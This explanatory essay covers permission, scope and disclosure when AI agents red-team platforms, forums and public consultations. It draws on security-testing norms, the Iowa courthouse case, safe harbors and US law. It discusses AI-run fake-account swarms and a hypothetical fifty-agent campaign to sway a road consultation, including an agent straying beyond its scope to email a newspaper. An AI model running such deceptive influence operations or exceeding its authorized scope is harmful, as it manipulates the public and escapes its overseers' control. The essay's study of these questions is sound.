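# Permission, scope and disclosure when AI agents are used to test platforms, communities and institutions

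## Background: testing systems that belong to someone else

Red-teaming means acting as an attacker to find a system's weaknesses before a real attacker does. It is routine in computer security, where companies hire testers to try to break into their networks and then fix the holes the testers find. Security researchers have rules about who must agree to a test, what the testers may touch, and who hears about the results.

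Researchers also run tests on groups of people. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately puts individuals or communities at some risk to learn from what happens. Its examples include two uninvited tests. In one, academics sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the other, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments under invented identities in a Reddit debating forum. It is far from obvious that rules written for company networks can be used to decide what those researchers should have done.

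### Commissioned and uninvited tests

Before the first attack in a commissioned test, the testers and the organisation that hires them (the host) agree on written "rules of engagement". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as setting the scope of the test, the kind of attacker the testers should imitate, what they may not do, and the timetable for reporting and publishing. The testers must stay within these limits and report what they find, and the host must give them reasonable legal protection and let them publish after a grace period. The testers then attack, often while defenders try to stop them. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes those defenders as working over a significant period and in realistic conditions. Afterwards the testers demonstrate each weakness and work out a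 repair with the host.

NIST defines a *red team* as a group of people "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary. By that definition, an outsider who attacks without permission is not a red team, however good their motives. Everyday usage is looser and hides this distinction, which matters most here, so a separate term is useful. An *uninvited test* is a test of a system whose owner has not agreed to it. Suppose a customer of an online shop notices that the web address of her receipt ends in a number. She changes the last digit to see whether a stranger's receipt comes up. It does, and she tells the shop the same afternoon. She may have helped the shop, but it had no say in what she tried, when she tried it or whose receipt she saw.

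Three norms govern security testing. Authorization is permission to carry out a test, which must come from someone entitled to give it. Scope is the stated limits on the test's targets, methods, duration and data, along with the conditions for stopping. Disclosure is reporting what the test found, normally first to the party able to fix the weakness and later to the public.

In a commissioned test, the system's owner takes part in decisions about authorization, scope and disclosure. Without the owner, there is no authorization, and any commitments on scope and disclosure are only promises that the testers make to themselves. Uninvited testers can write down careful limits and keep to them, but the same people set the limits, judge whether they have crossed them, and choose who hears about it.

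In the AI industry, "red-teaming" usually means attacking an AI model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), for example, describes red-team members who probe AI systems to test their safety mechanisms. But when AI agents imitate an influence operation against a forum, the AI does the probing and the target is made up largely of people.

### Systems, operations and agents

A sociotechnical system is one that depends on people and their rules as much as on software. On a neighbourhood forum, for example, the software stores the posts, but whether a fake recommendation for a plumber stays up depends on whether a member reports it, whether the forum has a rule against advertising, and whether a volunteer moderator looks in that evening. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming should examine this whole arrangement, including incentives and organisational structure,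 not just the product. That is sensible advice, but if a system's weak point is somebody's trust or tiredness, testing it means doing something to that person.

An influence operation is an organised, usually disguised, effort to change what people believe or do, or to make a view look more widely supported than it is. One suspected example involves Southern California's regional air-quality agency, which in 2025 proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation carried by Government Technology, reports that more than 20,000 messages opposing the proposal arrived through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered advocacy platform. Agency staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three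 of them knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent.

Five replies are too few to show whether the residents agreed to the messages, and the agency drew no firm conclusion. This was an aggressive but ordinary lobbying campaign if they did agree, but if they didn't, somebody manufactured public opinion and signed real people's names to it. The emails might be identical either way, which is one reason public bodies find such operations hard to spot.

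An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions on its own over many steps, such as browsing, posting or sending email. Someone who tells an assistant to buy the cheapest train ticket for Friday, and lets it search, compare, fill in the form and pay, is using an agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists web search and online purchases as typical tasks, and describes the tools that make them possible, including memory and a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such products, includes only systems that can change things in the world through their tools, so it excludes those that only converse. A resident who asks a chatbot for a letter of objection and pastes it into the council's web form is therefore not using an agent in this sense.

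The boundary affects how to read the evidence. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, including consultations on local development plans in the United Kingdom. But they count ordinary chatbots as agents, and in almost all of their cases a person generated text with a model and then handled the rest of the process by hand. They did not yet see agents navigating government websites on their own. Similarly, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of agents are running influence operations at scale. The components exist, and Schroeder and colleagues expect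 mixtures of human operators and AI to come first.

An earlier article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), describes what the full version would involve. A set of AI-run accounts would keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying their tone, adjust to the replies they get, and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts tended to give themselves away through repetition, but the newer kind could look like many unconnected people who happen to agree. That appearance makes them dangerous because people take cues from what their peers seem to think, and independent opinions deserve more weight than repeats of a single one.

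How well this would work on a real public is uncertain. The same article describes the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI may remove the limits of cost and speed that constrained the campaign's human operators, but audiences may still be as hard to persuade as they were then. A researcher who wants to find out has a reason to test it on a live system.

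### Who a test affects

A test can affect four parties. The owner is the person or body with legal control of the system. The users are the individuals who write, read or submit things on it. Some groups of users also form a community that makes and enforces its own rules, usually through volunteers. Where the system serves an institution, the fourth party is the public that relies on that institution, including people who have never opened its website.

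For a company's payroll server, these parties are almost one and the same. The company owns the machine, its employees use it on the company's terms, no community governs it, and outsiders hardly depend on it. The employees do have a separate stake, since the server holds their bank details and a careless tester could expose them. But the company has a duty to protect its employees and would bear much of the loss, so its permission is a fairly good substitute for theirs. Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional security red-teaming focuses mainly on harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. That focus is reasonable when the organisation giving permission can represent nearly everyone with something at stake.

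A forum is different because one company owns the servers, volunteer moderators write and enforce the local rules, and members assume they are talking to people. The company could approve a test with fake accounts while the moderators forbade it, and a member who had confided in one of those accounts could reasonably be angry with both. Sen and colleagues hold that merely using a platform is not meaningful agreement to take part in research. They recommend that researchers who cannot ask each individual seek approval from the platform, its administrators or the moderators. They also concede that it is often hard to say who belongs to a "community" or who may speak for it. Researchers also cannot choose who will be exposed, because anyone can come across a bot's public posts.

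In a public consultation, the city owns the website and some residents use it. The largest of the four parties may be everyone else in the city, who never use the website but live with the decision. Their interests can differ from those of city officials. Officials might prefer that nobody learn how easily their consultation can be rigged, or they might welcome a test that residents would resent for adding fake participants to their own debate.

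In the California case, the air agency estimated that the rules would have prevented nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them by seven votes to five. Nobody can show that the emails decided the vote, since a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge and many residents opposed the rules in person. If the 20,000 emails had been an experiment approved by the agency's security staff, the staff could have given permission to test the agency's inbox, but it is hard to see how they could have consented on behalf of the people who breathe the air.

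### An example: fifty accounts and a road

Governments already have to deal with automated responses to consultations. A 2023 UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses, and the health department classified 90,835 of them (76 percent) as the work of bots. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore studied the episode and found that almost all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). Four out of five of the remaining respondents supported restrictions, so removing the flagged responses reversed the apparent balance of opinion. The department excluded the flagged responses from its analysis (Bowthorpe, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, 2026).

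That headline is probably overstated. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, and all but two answered only three questions. A simple script could do that without any AI model. Maani and Gilmore could not independently check the department's classification or identify who was responsible. If the classification is right, the department caught a crude and enormous operation, and we can learn little from that about a small, careful one.

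Suppose a city is holding an online consultation on a new road. Anyone with an email address can register, state support or opposition, and add a comment, and the council will vote after the consultation closes. A university group wants to know whether 50 AI-run accounts, each with its own style and reasons, could change the result. If 400 residents respond and favour the road by 220 to 180, adding 50 false responses against it would create a majority of 230 to 220 against, though only one in nine responses would be false.

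Before the first account registers, the group would have to decide:

- Whom to ask. The council is the obvious candidate, but the officials who read the responses may be part of what the group wants to test, and a warning could change how they read. The group could ask a senior official to keep the secret, or its own university's ethics committee, or residents, or nobody.
- What to post. The accounts could tick boxes and write nothing. They could also repeat arguments that real residents have made, or invent a child who walks to school along the route. They might reply to other people's comments, or the group might forbid it.
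- When to stop. The group could set a date, or a number of posts. It would also need a plan for the day a councillor quotes one of the accounts in a meeting, or an agent leaves the consultation site and starts emailing the local newspaper.
- Whom to tell. The council needs to know which responses to discard, and it needs to know before it votes. Residents who argued with the accounts may feel that they have a claim to hear as well. If the test succeeds, a full public report would also be a set of instructions for the next person who wants to stop a road.

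## Authorization: what an owner's permission does

The university group in the road example had to work out whom to ask for permission. Professional testers seldom have to, because the client comes to them. They are still careful about the permission itself, partly because much of their work could be a crime without it.

### From contract to report

In a penetration test, testers imitate real attackers to find ways past a system's defences. A hospital, for example, might hire a security firm to try to break into its patient records. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published for US federal agencies, describes how to run a penetration test.

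Before the testers attack anything, they and the hospital's security staff write an assessment plan, and the hospital's management approves it. The plan has to specify what the test covers, who may carry it out, how and when they will work, how they will handle sensitive data, and what happens if something goes wrong. Rules of engagement can accompany the plan or replace it. They cover the same points and also authorize things that the hospital's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server.

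The plan lists the network addresses of the target machines and of any machines the testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the hospital can't do without for a day. It describes the testers' methods in enough detail that the hospital knows, for example, how they will obtain any passwords they plan to crack. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state prohibited activities "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation".

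The plan also includes current phone numbers for a main and a reserve contact on each side. These matter most when the hospital keeps the test secret from its own staff. If the staff notice the attack, as the hospital hopes they will, someone has to stop them from reporting it to outside authorities as a real breach. The plan should therefore set out how to handle an alarm, whether anyone must inform the police beforehand, and who will do it. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest a one- or two-page memo that testers can show to anyone who challenges them. It lists what the testers may and may not do, and whom to call to check.

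Testers log each action during the test, with the time and the tool they used. They report critical weaknesses at once. To depart from the plan, they need permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or whoever is in command. If they come across a real intruder, they should leave the affected systems alone while the hospital responds. Their final report describes each weakness, rates the risk and advises on repairs.

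### What makes a permission valid

A signed plan authorizes a test only if the signer has authority over the target, the plan specifies what the testers may do, and anyone else who owns part of the system has agreed separately.

A hospital's head of security can authorize an attack on the hospital's servers, but one mistyped digit in the address list could send the testers to someone else's server, over which the head of security has no authority. Scarfone and colleagues therefore tell testers to verify that the client controls every public internet address on the list. Public registration records can help.

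Vague wording causes a different problem. "Test our security" might mean scanning the network or dressing as a nurse to enter the records office at night. A manager who meant only the scan is unlikely to back the testers when the night guard calls.

Separate agreement matters because few organisations own everything they use. If the hospital keeps its records on a cloud company's machines, an attack on those machines could disturb the company's other customers. The cloud company usually has to consent in writing too, as do organisations that share a machine.

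### The Dallas County courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's State Court Administration hired Coalfire, a security firm, to test the state courts' computer systems and buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the terms allowed Coalfire's testers to impersonate staff, use false pretences, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to subvert alarms, force doors open or go anywhere that required protective equipment.

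Some time after midnight on 11 September, two of the testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, found a door of the Dallas County courthouse unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, then worked the latch open with a plastic cutting board. An alarm went off and they waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter with the names and mobile numbers of state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies called some of those employees and seemed satisfied.

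Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He thought the cutting board broke the rule against forcing doors, and he said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One contact on the letter had not answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The men spent nearly 24 hours in jail before they were released on $100,000 bail. They faced felony charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020.

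The testers and their client gave different accounts of what the contract allowed. The court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records and not for "forced entry into a building", but the Associated Press found that the contract seemed to provide for attempts to break into the courthouses. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers' own account, says that the client authorized physical tests at five sites and specifically asked for covert entry after hours. According to the Associated Press (2019), a law firm that the courts hired to investigate concluded that the contract's language was ambiguous. The firm found no deception or ill intent on either side.

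The authority behind the contract was more doubtful. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said that the state owned some things in the building and the county owned others, and that his company hadn't known this. The law firm thought the state courts could probably manage security in the areas they oversaw, but it was unsure about the parts of the building outside the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. On that view, testers might have had permission to enter a courtroom but not to use the corridor leading to it. A state senator, Amy Sinclair, went further and argued that the courts should not authorize break-ins at buildings they neither owned nor guarded.

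Nobody had obtained the county's separate agreement. McAndrew said the client did not want Coalfire to warn local police, and that state officials never warned them either. There was a decent reason for secrecy, since deputies who expect a burglar are a poor test of how deputies respond to burglars. But the courts could have told one senior county official and kept the deputies in the dark. At the state courts' own building, by the testers' account, a state trooper came across them, checked their authorization and let them carry on. (The Associated Press reported at the time that they had entered that building undetected.)

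The courts seem to have accepted much of this criticism. They apologised to the sheriffs and governing boards of two counties, in a statement reproduced in Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019). Iowa's chief justice banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also required that a lawyer review every testing contract and that court administrators confer with local officials. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on informing law enforcement before future tests of public bodies.

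De Mercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff, and settled on 21 January 2026 for $600,000. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, describes a payment in return for a release and the dismissal of the suit. The settlement did not decide who could permit entry to the building, although the two men regard it as confirmation that their work was authorized. Diaz blames a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts, and adds that the courts were immune from suit. The courts therefore paid nothing under the settlement, even though they wrote the unclear permission. The two men who relied on that permission spent six years clearing their names.

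### Standing permission

An owner can authorize a test without hiring the tester. In a vulnerability disclosure programme, an organisation publishes rules under which outsiders may look for weaknesses and report them. A bug bounty also pays for useful reports. If the online shop in the earlier example had run such a programme, and its rules covered the receipts page, the customer who changed a digit might have had permission in advance.

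Many programmes include a safe harbor, in which the organisation promises to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the policy of a company that hosts such programmes, provides that an organisation should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith and may not withdraw protection retroactively. Without these provisions, an owner could invite research and then declare it unauthorized after reading an embarrassing report. Adopting the safe harbor does not widen the programme's scope, so a researcher who tests a system outside that scope needs some other permission.

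The published rules replace the negotiation between client and testers. IBM, for instance, tells researchers to stop and notify the company once they confirm a weakness or encounter any sensitive data. They may not use the weakness to reach other systems, and IBM does not authorize tests that overload a network. Some programmes also restrict tools. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), HackerOne treats a programme's ban on automated tools as binding, so a researcher who runs a scanner breaks the code of conduct however good the finding is. Owners can also stop inviting tests. According to the same audit, curl, an open-source software project, decided to end its bounty after receiving many poor AI-generated reports.

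A company that runs a programme, like the state courts in Iowa, can give permission only for what it controls. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tells researchers that it "cannot authorize out-of-scope testing in the name of third parties". But if a report affects another company's service, GitHub won't identify the researcher without the researcher's written permission, and it will share even anonymous details only after the other company promises in writing not to sue or go to the police.

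Many programmes also exclude social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access, even though real attackers do it constantly. Commissioned testers do it too, although Iowa's courts had a separate authorization document for it. A hired team can agree in advance on whom to deceive and when to stop, and someone at the client knows what is going on. But a public programme is open to any number of strangers. If it allowed deception, a help-desk worker might take ten calls a day from people pretending to be locked-out colleagues, with no way to tell the researchers from the thieves.

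The results would often be less useful as well. Owners already know that a tired employee can fall for a plausible story, and another example mostly embarrasses the employee, whereas a newly discovered flaw in a login page is something the owner can fix. Scarfone and colleagues warn about this embarrassment even in commissioned tests, and say that organisations should use the results to improve security and not to single people out. An influence operation on a forum consists entirely of social engineering, so a typical bug bounty is unlikely to permit imitating one.

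### Safe harbors for AI research

To test whether a chatbot will write propaganda, a researcher has to ask it for propaganda, which the terms of service often forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Some AI companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to make the final decision on who had acted in good faith.

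Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer both a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorized under anti-hacking law and waive conflicting terms of service for that work only. If somebody else sued the researchers, the company would say publicly that they had acted in good faith. Under the technical one, the company would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, provide independent review of access requests, hear appeals, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It could not refuse research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

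In return, researchers would test only systems within scope and report weaknesses promptly. They would keep details confidential for an agreed period, and avoid invading privacy, disrupting systems or harming users' experience. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and other independent bodies vet applicants and answer for any misuse by the people they approved.

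OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading an early draft. Other developers moved slowly, and a year later *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports the company's reasoning that US prosecutors' policy on good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The promises in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal, with an added promise not to report the researcher. To qualify, research must aim to find or correct a flaw or an unintended outcome, and be carried out in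 a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". Withholding findings until the company pays, or copying the system to build a competitor, may disqualify the research.

All this applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and only to research that the researcher reports to that company. Suppose the university group rents a model from a company that has adopted the framework. The group could probably ask the model to invent fifty residents with fifty grievances about a road, to learn whether it refuses. It could report the result and expect to keep its account. Once the group posts those residents' opinions on a council's website, it is testing the council, which the framework does not permit it to do. The model's owner could still confirm that the group had studied its model in good faith, but the council would not have to take that into account.

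A forum that runs its own AI filter for spotting fake accounts would fall in between if it adopted the framework for that filter. Researchers could then argue that sending fake accounts past the filter is research on the forum's AI system, even though members would read whatever got through. The condition about avoiding harm counts against this argument, and a closed copy of the forum with no members would be a much safer place to run the test.

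### Duties on both sides

A safe harbor mostly lists what an owner will not do. Sinha and colleagues (2025) also want AI red teams and their hosts to owe each other active help, as they do in cyber red teaming. The host would specify what evidence it needs to make repairs. The red team would use its experience to improve the rules of engagement, then put the host's goals ahead of its own curiosity. The two would agree in advance on who will tell other affected parties about a weakness. If that is the host's job, it would keep the red team informed, and the red team would consider following up if nothing happens.

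Sinha and colleagues give an example of poor coordination. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues also consider the objection that AI is different enough from ordinary software to need its own institutions and rules. They reply that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or in the software around it.

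That is a good argument for treating commissioned tests of an AI product like those of any other product. It helps less with a forum or a consultation, because both lists cover only the duties between the red team and the host, and not duties to the people who use the system. A careful host could write protections for those people into the rules of engagement, but neither list requires it.

### What a platform company can sign away

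Suppose the company that owns a discussion forum agrees to let the university group run fifty AI accounts there for a month. The company can waive its ban on fake accounts, promise not to sue, provide server logs, delete the posts afterwards, and decide whether to tell its own fraud team. The group would then have written permission from a signer with clear authority over the servers, which De Mercurio and Wynn did not have for the courthouse corridor.

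The company can't waive other people's rights. The firm that supplies the AI model may forbid customers to create fake people with it, and the forum can't override that rule. If an agent follows a link and starts posting on another site, the forum's permission doesn't cover what it does there. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company's safe harbor protects researchers from civil claims but not from criminal liability, so prosecutors can still bring charges even if the company doesn't object.

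The hardest question about an owner's permission is how far it covers the members. Scarfone and colleagues advise lawyers to consider privacy before a test begins, because testers may capture data that does not belong to the organisation. Such data is a side issue when the test captures a hospital's network traffic, but on a forum, members wrote nearly everything of interest, often to people they took for other members. Suppose a member spends an evening comforting one of the researchers' fifty accounts over a divorce that never happened. The company can waive its own complaint against the researchers, but it is much less clear that it can waive hers.

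## Good faith: what the law excuses without permission

If the university group never asks the forum company for permission, it has no contract or safe harbor to rely on. It may still be acting legally. In the United States, that depends mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking statute whose prohibitions were unclear for most of its history.

### Open and closed gates

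The provision that worries researchers makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It applies to practically any computer connected to the internet, and the maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Victims can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary of a recent case, lists what they must show, including losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

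The CFAA does not define authorization, but it defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get or change information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". In one case, an 18-month prison sentence came to depend largely on the meaning of "so" in that definition.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for an acquaintance in return for about $5,000. The acquaintance was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his own valid login, but he knew his department allowed searches only for police work. The government argued that the word "so" in the statute's definition covered any clearly stated limit on the manner or circumstances of a search, including an employer's policy. Writing for a six-to-three majority in *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) rejected that reading and reversed the conviction. She read "so"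 as referring to the only manner the definition had already mentioned, which is using a computer that the person may access. Under this reading, an employee commits the crime if he opens a computer folder that is closed to him, even if he could have asked for a paper copy, but not if he opens a permitted folder for a bad reason.

Liability therefore depends on what Barrett called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", which asks whether a person can enter a system or an area within it. She added that the government's reading would have made millions of people criminals, including anyone who breaks Facebook's rules by using a pseudonym.

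If motive doesn't determine whether a gate is open, researchers can't rely on good intentions to excuse passing through a closed one. The customer who changed the last digit of her receipt's web address meant well, but the provision has no exception for that. Her position depends on whether a guessable number counts as a gate, and the Court didn't settle what a gate is. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, points to two footnotes that are hard to reconcile. One suggests that the test is authentication, such as a password check. The other leaves open whether a contract or a policy can also close a gate. Kerr, a law professor who had argued for a narrow reading in a brief to the Court, thinks judges will have to distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps", and that authentication is probably the right test.

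### Breaking a platform's terms

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already considered the central question about fake accounts, whether researchers can be prosecuted for creating them in breach of a website's terms. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove wanted to test whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fake job seekers, post fake jobs, and compare how each candidate ranked. The websites' terms of service forbade false information or fake accounts. The researchers sued before starting, arguing that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. A Justice Department official said he did not expect such a prosecution, but he would not rule it out.

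Judge John Bates avoided the constitutional question by finding that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA. Terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give poor warning of criminal liability. Enforcing them with prison sentences would also make each webmaster "his own legislature". When a criminal statute remains ambiguous, courts should choose the narrower reading. In his view, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an authentication gate, which checks that the user has a right to the information. A researcher who logs in to a test account with a made-up username and password does not bypass such a gate.

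The decision does not bind other courts, and Bates noted that breaking the terms may still lead to civil liability under other laws. He also left open whether researchers could use false or borrowed business credentials to reach the non-public parts of a site.

Wilson and Mislove's plan was also much less deceptive than an imitation influence operation. They intended to state in every fake profile and job advertisement that the person or job was not real. Human readers would see this immediately, but a ranking algorithm could still process the profile. The same disclosure would invalidate most tests of whether people fall for a fake account.

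An owner who discovers a test can change its legal position by sending the tester a letter telling them to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court ruling about a company that accessed Facebook with passwords users had willingly shared. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a letter telling it to stop was unauthorized under the CFAA. It is less clear whether an owner can also use such a letter to bar someone from pages that anyone may read without logging in, and Bates did not decide this. But posting on a forum normally requires an account, so an uninvited test may be lawful only until the owner notices it and objects.

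AI agents also raise the question of who accesses a computer when a program does the clicking. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon from within customers' own accounts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the customer was probably the one accessing Amazon, and that the agent was only a tool. The court lifted an order barring the agent from the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected a further request from Amazon in September.

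It mattered to the ruling that Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's computer, which then communicated with Amazon. Cooley notes that a company whose servers contacted the website directly, or which controlled its agent more closely, might still be liable. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises that the judges ruled only on "access" under the anti-hacking laws, not on other claims. The ruling is little help to a university group that sends fifty agents to a forum, because on this reasoning the group is the user and therefore the one accessing the forum, whether or not anyone was watching when the agents posted.

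### The Justice Department's policy

The provision has no exception for good motives, so the Department of Justice wrote one into its instructions to prosecutors. In May 2022 it announced that, for the first time, its policy was not to charge good-faith security research. The policy, set out in the manual section *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, has four elements.

The first is purpose. The researcher must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction. The shop's customer probably qualifies if she only wanted to know whether receipts were exposed, but she doesn't if she also wanted to see what her neighbour had bought. The manual's example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort money from the owner.

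The object of the research must be "a security flaw or vulnerability". The manual defines neither term, which causes most of the difficulty with forums.

The researcher must also work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". "Any" is strict, but "designed" refers to the plan rather than the outcome. A researcher who takes care but accidentally crashes a server therefore has a better case than a careless one who happens to break nothing. The customer could strengthen her case by stopping after one stranger's receipt instead of using a script to open ten thousand.

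The last element is that the researcher must use the findings "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of device or online service, or of the people who use it. Since this need only be the primary use, the researcher can presumably also get a publication or a bounty out of the work. The customer who tells the shop the same afternoon is in a strong position, unlike a researcher who mainly wants to sell the flaw.

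The policy also reduces how often anyone needs this excuse. Prosecutors may not bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of a public website, and the department's examples include using pseudonyms on social networks and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. But once an owner has revoked access in a clear written message that the person receives and understands, the department treats any further access as unauthorized.

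The policy is weaker than a law. Under the manual, nobody can rely on it to create an enforceable right, so a defendant can't ask a judge to dismiss a charge because it breaks the policy. Instead, the department restrains its own prosecutors by requiring them to consult its computer crime specialists before charging anyone. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws and needn't follow the policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy was still in the manual in May 2026, unrevised since May 2022, but the department could change it without asking Congress.

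### Countries that put it in a statute

A few countries have written the protection into law. Researchers there can cite it in court, but they must meet a longer list of conditions.

Belgium's cybersecurity law of April 2024 lets people look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they have no fraudulent or harmful intent and do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw. They must send a first report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish their findings without the centre's agreement. Uninvited testers are therefore accountable to a public body, which learns of the test almost immediately, even if the owner would rather keep it private.

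Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must aim only to find vulnerabilities they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may not seek financial gain beyond their normal pay, disrupt a service, or alter data. They must report vulnerabilities at once to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days of the repair. The law also rules out techniques including overloading a service, stealing passwords, phishing and other social engineering.

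Britain has no such protection yet. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990 for researchers who meet certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 included the reform. In *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign called it "a genuine turning point" but said the test would be whether the defence proved clear and workable.

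People briefed on the details were less pleased. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports their account of the conditions:

- The defence would cover only scanning of systems that face the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not confirm that it was real.
- They would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, in a workforce of nearly 70,000.
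- They would have to do the work personally and could not direct others to do it.

According to the same account, the government fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The fear has some basis, since a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Industry bodies reply that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble convicting cybercriminals under them. In May the government was still refining the proposal and had not addressed whether a researcher who uses an AI agent to scan has done so "personally".

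For now British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion, often without a written policy as specific as the American one. One researcher, whose company works with the police, told a senior officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer advised the researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but it would be difficult to get insurance on the basis of that advice.

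### The copyright ruling on AI research

The US Justice Department took its definition of good-faith security research from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. US copyright law forbids people to break digital locks on protected works, including software. Every three years the Office considers which exceptions to recommend, and one of the existing exceptions covers security research.

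In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exception, to cover testing generative AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Register declined to recommend it because the obstacles the researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms of service, came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms. An exception to the ban on breaking locks would not have removed them. The Office did not find that red-teaming AI models is harmful, or that companies may punish it. But researchers who study what a model produces, rather than how someone might break into it, got no exception of their own.

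### Is openness to manipulation a security flaw?

An imitation influence operation is even less like breaking a lock. If the university group's fifty accounts got past the moderators and persuaded some members, it would be unclear whether the group had found "a security flaw or vulnerability".

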